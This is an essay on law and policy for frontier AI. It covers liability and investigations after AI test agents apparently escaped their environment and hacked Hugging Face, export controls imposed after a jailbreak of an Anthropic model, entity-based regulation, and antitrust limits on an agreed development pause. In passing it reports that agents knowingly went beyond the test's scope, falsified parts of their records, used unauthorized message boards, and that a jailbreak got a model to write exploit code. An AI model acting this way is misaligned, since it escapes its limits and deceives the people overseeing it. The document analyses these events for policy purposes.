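The evidence for ordinary negligence is better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, and it is hard to call a safeguard too expensive when the company already uses it elsewhere. OpenAI could answer that researchers have to lower safeguards to measure what a model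 can do. That would justify letting the models attempt attacks inside the test, but it would not justify failing to watch for attacks outside it.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger without locking the cage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tort law is harsher on tiger owners than he suggests, since most states hold them liable for injuries even if the lock was good. If courts similarly treated cyberattack tests as abnormally dangerous, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But they would still need a loss that the law compensates, and California restricts negligence claims for purely financial losses. A victim may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to respond to the attack.

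California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death or injury, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which looks like deception. But the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and lawyers could argue for years about whether this attack materially increased the risk of one.

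### What officials have done

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions on September 9, with answers due October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the FBI should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which would leave OpenAI out.

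California has gone furthest. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued in San Francisco on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims under public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The changes would include monitoring and secure testing, with penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). A private lawsuit, which OpenAI calls meritless, also seeks an order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

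The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, and if a court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. But in a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people misled, and OpenAI's safety claims reached a great many people.

The nuisance claim matters more for future safety because it could lead to an order before anybody else is hurt. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint knowing its dangers, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. If Bonta wins, a judge will in effect write a testing standard for one company. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles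 it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. The order would not bind OpenAI's competitors, which is a weakness of regulating through lawsuits, although OpenAI's objection is not a defence to the claims.

Investigations under existing law can also come late. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, but California's subpoena came more than two months after the attack. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that relays NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publishing only 27. If this is right, investigators used compulsory powers to uncover dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed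 voluntarily, but only after one of the incidents had become famous.

The public still learned a lot from voluntary access in this case. METR took no payment and obtained over a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledges that, when making judgement calls, it considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future, whereas a public inspector with a right of entry wouldn't depend on an invitation.

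### A duty on the agents themselves

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. When an employee commits a crime at work, American law often attributes both the act and the intent to the company. But an AI agent is not a legal person and has no duty to obey the CFAA, so it commits no crime that a prosecutor could attribute to anybody. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*).

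*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, proposes a way to fill this gap. They worry about agents that would do whatever their users wanted, including crimes. A boss who wants a rival's files stolen currently has to find people willing to risk prison, and some will refuse or talk to the police. An obedient agent would remove that obstacle. They argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of persons, and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts. Because fines and prison would not deter software, enforcement would have to work through the people who build and deploy it. For example, governments could demand evidence that an agent follows the law before using it in a powerful official role.

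The agent would have to obey the same ban on hacking as everyone else, but imposing such duties on software would be new and would probably need a statute. A court could take a smaller step without one by holding a company liable in tort for its agents' acts, as if the agents were employees. That would extend an existing doctrine, and it would cover the attack on Hugging Face without proof of what OpenAI's staff intended.

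Neither change would have stopped the agents in July, because they recognized that the attack was out of scope and went ahead anyway. A legal duty helps only if developers know how to train agents to comply reliably, including when the law is ambiguous or two countries' laws conflict. The incident suggests that developers don't yet know how to do this.

### Regulating the developer

Ramakrishnan also wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) for the Carnegie Endowment with Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office. They argue that a frontier AI statute should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample text would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

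Another objection to computing thresholds, besides the difficulty of updating them, is that they can miss capable or dangerous systems. OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly used less computing power in training than California's vetoed SB-1047 required for coverage, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Many small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model. A rule triggered by dangerous properties instead would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

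Rules about how AI is used can apply too broadly. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Rules about use can also fall short, because a user can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

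The attack on Hugging Face supports the case for entity-based regulation. It involved an unreleased model, no customers and a badly isolated test, so a rule about products or uses might not have covered it. A pre-release licence would not have covered it either, unless the licence also applied to development. An entity-based statute could require secure testing, incident reports and inspections whatever the model's size or purpose.

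Ball and Ramakrishnan present their approach as familiar. American regulators supervise many banks and insurers as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators can focus on each product, since a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A deployed AI system is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

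Applying this old technique to AI would require new legal duties. No existing banking or insurance statute lets an official inspect an AI laboratory, so Congress or a state would have to create that power. California's 2025 Act already combines the approaches. It uses a computing threshold to define frontier developers and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A spending threshold would leave gaps too. It exempts start-ups, which is part of its appeal, but a small company could copy or fine-tune a powerful model for far less than $1 billion. The threshold is a good way to find the companies that reach dangerous capabilities first, but it will become less useful as those capabilities get cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't specify what covered developers should have to do, so a legislature could adopt their threshold and require anything from a short annual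 report to a licence.

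## Using old executive powers to control new models

Earlier Congresses gave the president some broad powers that officials can use within hours and without a vote. These powers appeal to anyone who wants quick action on a dangerous model. But the legislators were mostly thinking about weapons, sanctions or wartime factories, so it is doubtful whether using the powers on AI models respects democratic limits.

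### What the old statutes allow

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, compared federal powers by how useful they would be for overseeing frontier AI and ranked five highest. Its benchmark was a demanding system in which the government would track and license frontier models' hardware, training and release.

| Power | What the government could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
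| Defense Production Act (1950) | Demand information from companies; put government orders first; allocate scarce goods such as chips | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence before a company sends software abroad or shares it with foreigners | Software that anyone can freely obtain is generally exempt |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Investigate or block transactions that involve foreigners | The threat must come largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
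| Conditions on federal money | Make contractors submit models for checks before release | A developer can turn the money down |
| Consumer-protection powers of the FTC | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices and settle on terms such as outside audits | It works one case at a time and suits weapons risks poorly |

A 1934 communications statute is much further down the list. It lets the president shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. A lawyer could argue that a data center is such a device, but no president has used the power.

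In theory, the Defense Production Act could cover almost everything in the Institute's system. The government could, for example, allocate chips only to companies that met its safety conditions. The Institute considers such a use unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive. Even during the Covid pandemic, officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made, never to stop a company from making something. The other powers leave gaps, since a developer can avoid export rules by publishing its software, or funding conditions by refusing the funds. The Institute also prefers legislation on democratic grounds, because it thinks presidents should hardly ever create a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress.

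The export rules contain the fastest tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers them, can notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to make Nvidia seek licences for selling certain chips to China and Russia. The Institute predicted that officials would soon find new uses for export controls in overseeing AI, and officials did so two years later.

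### Safety reports under the Defense Production Act

Joe Biden was the first president to use one of these statutes on frontier models. In October 2023 he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defense. Commerce had started demanding reports by the end of January 2024.

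Commerce had mostly used this power for one-time surveys of an industry, and it had last surveyed AI in 1994. Biden wanted reports to continue indefinitely. Republican officials and some industry lobbyists doubted this was legal, and one argument was that the Act concerns production rather than restriction. The Institute found the public arguments weak but thought such an aggressive peacetime use of the Act raised troubling questions about executive overreach.

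Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more sceptical. They describe the information power as one of several provisions that help officials administer the Act, and say its marginal role doesn't extend to governing AI. The disagreement is partly about different demands: Biden asked for information about models, whereas Ball and Frazier were responding to reports that Trump might make developers hand over the models themselves for vetting. Test results are much closer than models to what the Act lets officials collect.

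President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who wanted lasting safety reports had relied on an order that the next president could cancel. This has some democratic merit, since voters who disliked the order could elect a president who would revoke it, but they could not know what the rule would be after the next election.

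### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The NSA director would decide which models the scheme would cover, using a classified test of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

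The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies only to the section that sets up the voluntary scheme, and a later section preserves every agency's existing legal authority. So the Commerce Department's action ten days later didn't violate the order, although most readers of the disclaimer would have thought the president had ruled it out.

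At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models it had released days earlier: Mythos 5, the more powerful version, for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026), including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

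The government apparently acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

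The administration has explained itself only briefly. Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter. After lifting the controls, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

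The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of attempts, and CAISI had tested the safeguards and praised them. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and no procedure for a hearing or an appeal, and the detailed terms of the commitments are secret.

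Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested the change, which he called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch by July 8. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained such reviews were not sustainable, and describes the arrangement as ad hoc.

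### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This gives the directive a better democratic foundation than the phrase "old powers" implies, because Congress passed the Act only eight years earlier, with new technologies in mind, and expressly allowed Commerce to impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence. But the same section provides for several agencies to identify those technologies together, so a critic could ask whether Lutnick was entitled to skip that step, though Kessler evidently thinks he was.

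The other provision is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is a poor fit for a directive that covered nearly every foreigner, and Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

Both provisions apply only to exports, and it isn't clear that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it "releases" the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Customers of Fable 5 never see the weights or the source code, so the directive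 had a much stronger legal basis for foreign Anthropic employees who work with the weights than for customers.

Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using this method, called distillation. The essay compares it to working backwards from a program's object code to its source code, which a skilled programmer can sometimes do. The regulations still exclude object code from this kind of export, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough in the past to make something an export of this kind.

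The administration had given up a stronger legal position a year earlier. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of certain advanced models on the government's list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Even that rule would have applied more clearly to the weights than to ordinary use of a model.

No court has settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 because its Canadian engineers had lost access to Fable 5, a harm it called "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so Commerce can rely on the same reading of the law again. An attempt to license every frontier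 model this way would also face the major questions doctrine, which a short order about one company's products might avoid.

Court review may be weak. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for claiming that an agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required procedure. A challenger has to argue instead that the officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute altogether. The developer has the most at stake but may not want to sue. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by cooperating with the government than by going to court. This is probably good advice for a company that has a model offline and the government as a customer, but if every developer follows it, judges will rarely decide what the power covers.

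### The case for the June directive

Supporters of the directive can point first to its speed. Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening, and Congress could not have done anything comparable in a month. Speed matters when hackers could exploit a flaw as soon as they learn of it.

The security concern was also reasonable in general. Ball and Frazier cite a British government test in which an earlier version of Mythos carried out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept similar abilities from the public, officials had good reason to worry about a way to bypass them. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes how the administration used its power, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

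Finally, the controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic produced a better filter in that time, and customers got the models back. But Legion's complaint shows that the controls harmed some businesses that had done nothing wrong.

These arguments support having a fast power to suspend a model, but they don't show that officials used it well here. If other models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic claimed, withdrawing Fable 5 left attackers with roughly the same options as before. Officials may have had classified evidence of something worse, but the public cannot tell whether they did.

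Export law was also an odd tool for this danger. The directive applied only to foreigners, but American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. Everyone lost access because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship. If the government issues another directive, Anthropic may be able to keep serving Americans, and the government could not then use export law to stop them from misusing the model. The same directive would also not help against a model that its developer had already published for download, since the regulations generally exempt published software.

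### Secrecy and favouritism

The strongest objections concern how officials made and reversed the decision. Lutnick acted without notice or a hearing, and the public saw his letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. Ackerman's proposed escalator for emergencies would have required a vote of Congress after a week or two, but these controls lasted longer without one.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against the practice. The Center is a progressive advocacy organization that wants Congress to intervene, and it selects its evidence to support that demand. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together gave the president control over which models reach the public, when, and who gets them early. It gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly giving a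 new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the Center argues that no published rule would prevent it.

Anthropic's history with the administration makes favouritism a more practical worry. Judge Rita Lin found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also found that it had denied Anthropic the notice required by due process. But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington decided the parallel case for the Pentagon on September 25, holding that the department was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both cases concern the Pentagon's refusal to deal with Anthropic, and neither court ruled on the export controls.

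The government's treatment of the two companies could reflect either a fair process or an unfair one. OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon for classified work, also had to delay a broad release, so the government wasn't restricting only a company it disliked. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order. That difference could be innocent, since GPT-5.6 was not yet public and Fable 5 already was. Without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether officials treated similar cases the same way.

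It is equally hard to say whether OpenAI's delay was voluntary. The Center sees the June directive as an implicit threat to every other developer, and the timing supports this, because OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. Ball and Frazier had argued in May, before any such threat, that developers would have their own reasons to accept a short review, because no company wants to have skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and cooperation might keep a compulsory system away. Anthropic had itself limited the first version of Mythos to selected users in the spring. The best evidence that cooperation is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request and suffered no penalty. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who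 took part, so outsiders might never hear of such a case.

Under Ball and Frazier's own plan, officials would use existing powers less coercively. CAISI would test models that developers volunteered and pass any serious findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others repair their systems. Congress created the fund for incidents of this sort, so the plan stretches the law much less than the export directive did. The plan would give defenders a few weeks' head start, but it could not stop a developer from releasing a model that would be dangerous however well those systems were repaired.

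### The unpublished framework and the bills in Congress

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. The leading developers had not seen its details before officials briefed them (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). In early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still secret on October 6, when Democrats in Congress were again demanding answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its later model, GPT-6 Astra, for review and found the process productive.

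Some of the secrecy is defensible. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But officials could keep the test secret and still publish the deadlines, the name of the person who decides, and how to contest a decision.

On August 3, five Democratic senators argued for openness because customers who fear that an American model could disappear overnight without explanation may switch to Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can turn off. The senators asked for a statutory framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In September, a coalition including ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further and asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment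 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, prefers the voluntary commitments that developers made with the White House that month, but objects that they leave unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. These groups want different amounts of regulation, but they all want to know the limits of the government's power.

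Several bills, all still proposals in November 2026, would have changed what happened in June. The FRONTIER Act would have required Lutnick to defend the restriction at a hearing, and a narrow jailbreak would probably not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk under it. Anthropic's draft would have required him to go to a federal judge before imposing the restriction. The American AI Security Act would have moved the examination to the weeks before release, when a delay disrupts fewer customers.

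Passing one of them would not by itself end the use of export letters. Commerce would keep its powers under the 2018 Act, and an official who could choose between a public hearing and a private letter would have an obvious reason to choose the letter. The Center for American Progress recommends that disclosure and court review apply to any restriction on a model, whichever authority the government uses. To achieve that, a drafter would also have to amend the export statute, including its exemption from ordinary court review.

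## Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

Antitrust law limits what developers can do together, whereas the laws in the earlier sections mostly limit what officials can do to developers. It may forbid developers to agree on a slowdown even if they all think it would make the public safer. An agreed pause may therefore need a change in the law before anyone can safely sign it, even though it seems modest because it needs no licence or new agency.

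### Amodei's call to slow down together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. In 2023 he had seen little use in a pause, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Two developments changed his view. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI systems had been helping to build their successors much faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is an expert's guess, and he offers no calculation for it.

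By "pacing" Amodei means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm this. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
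3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law mainly affects the second step. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and the law firm Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in which he mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions". In the firm's example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer could continue. Developers might also limit the computing power they use in training, or their use of AI to build better AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed Amodei's call the same day.

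A company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but its competitors may overtake it. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, reviews this argument in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He quotes Anthropic's research institute, which wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. He also cites the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

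This argument is about the race between developers. A company can still make itself safer by pausing alone, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can fix a badly isolated test on its own, but if the danger comes from models that nobody knows how to control, its delay may only mean that another company builds them first.

Whether developers need a binding agreement depends on how much each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two developers values a joint pause at 4, a continued race at 2 and pausing alone at 0. If continuing alone is worth 3, each will want to pause once it knows that the other has, so reliable verification is enough. If continuing alone is worth 5, each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so the pause will hold only if the penalty for breaking it is more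 than 1. Anthropic's institute says it expects the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which fits the first case. A paper by Amanda Askell and others, which Felstead quotes, fits the second, because it describes developers who each believe that defecting is in their interest.

### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. An unwritten understanding between competitors is enough to count as an agreement. But companies that merely act alike don't violate Section 1, even if each is watching the others.

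Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without examining the reasons for them. Price fixing is one. Another is an output restriction, an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce, develop or sell. If oil companies agree to pump less, a court won't ask whether they did it for the climate. A coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree not to develop or release products for a time.

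Courts make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play each other without some agreed rules, but it still struck down the limits. Developers could argue that safe frontier models also depend on shared rules, but they already sell models without such rules. They might do better to argue that judges have never dealt with an agreement like this, since courts sometimes hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements.

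The Justice Department can prosecute antitrust violations as crimes, and it, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil suits. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses, and a court can make a single participant pay the whole sum. Customers might struggle to prove how much they lost from a two-month delay in a model's release. Even so, Felstead points out that a company's general counsel has to decide whether to risk years of litigation, and may advise against a pause that would have survived in court.

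### One pause in four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then study the capability and add safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

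*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of four ways developers could organize an agreed slowdown.

| Version | What each developer promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; it responds to public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | To pause when an auditor reports that any participant's model has failed | Uncertain |
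| Pausing agreement | To test, notify and pause under a contract with its competitors | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; it obeys a statute or regulation | None from obeying |

Suppose one company's model turns out to be able to design a pathogen. Under voluntary pausing, a competitor that reads about this decides for itself whether to stop, whereas under a pausing agreement it has promised the first company to stop.

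The auditor-run version is meant to avoid that promise, because each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, and each would have little reason to sign unless the others did. The Supreme Court considered this kind of structure in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, listing all eight as recipients and asking for the same restrictions. The Court upheld a finding of conspiracy, although no direct evidence showed that the distributors had agreed with each other. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would at least give developers an argument for the rule of reason.

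Most of the features that make a pause reliable would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A written commitment supplies its terms. The duty to notify competitors shows that they communicated, and verification suggests that each relied on the others. A penalty for leaving early shows that the companies weren't deciding independently. Removing these features would lower developers' legal risk but also take away their reasons to trust one another. Ordinary cartels need the same features, because every member is tempted to cheat. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the published rates that let railway cartels catch members who were secretly cutting prices. The purposes differ, but a court applying the per se rule can't take them into account.

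There may be a partial way round this. Each company could announce its own conditions for pausing, admit evaluators and let them publish what they find. Competitors could then see that it had stopped, without any promises between them. This could work if continuing alone is worth 3 in the example above, but not if it is worth 5. The announcements would also need careful wording. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. The FTC relied on a separate statute that doesn't require a completed agreement. A company would therefore be much safer saying "we will pause when our model fails this test" than "we will pause if our competitors do", though only the second statement gives competitors a reason to stop.

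### Safety as a defence

If a court did apply the rule of reason, developers would want to argue that the pause prevented a disaster. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle to that argument. The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason did not allow defendants to argue that competition was bad for their industry.

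Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second reason is weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A stronger distinction is that the engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as difficult ones, whereas an evaluation-based pause starts only when a particular model fails a particular test. But the justification for the pause would still be that unrestricted competition produces something too dangerous. The Court said that an industry making that kind of argument should take it to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

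### The dispute over an exemption

Developers have asked for an antitrust exemption, but reports differ on its scope. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as wanting a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a "broad exemption" that would let companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver covering only conversations would not protect companies that then agreed to slow down.

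The phrase in that headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that large companies can afford new rules more easily than newcomers can, and that an exemption would also let those companies coordinate. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects similar doubts from other officials. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also thinks the current framework is adequate and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.

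These officials have good grounds for their position on sharing information about threats. If one company tells another about a new jailbreak, or about accounts that hackers are using, both can defend themselves better and each remains free to decide what to build. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate antitrust law. The statement does not cover an agreement about when to release a model or how fast to improve it, because such an agreement takes the decision away from each company.

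Some cases combine the two, such as efforts to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that American companies could share signs of this copying, but might also need to restrict their new models to trusted customers at the same time, since a laboratory could need access to only one comparable model. A court could treat such joint restrictions as an output restriction. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying.

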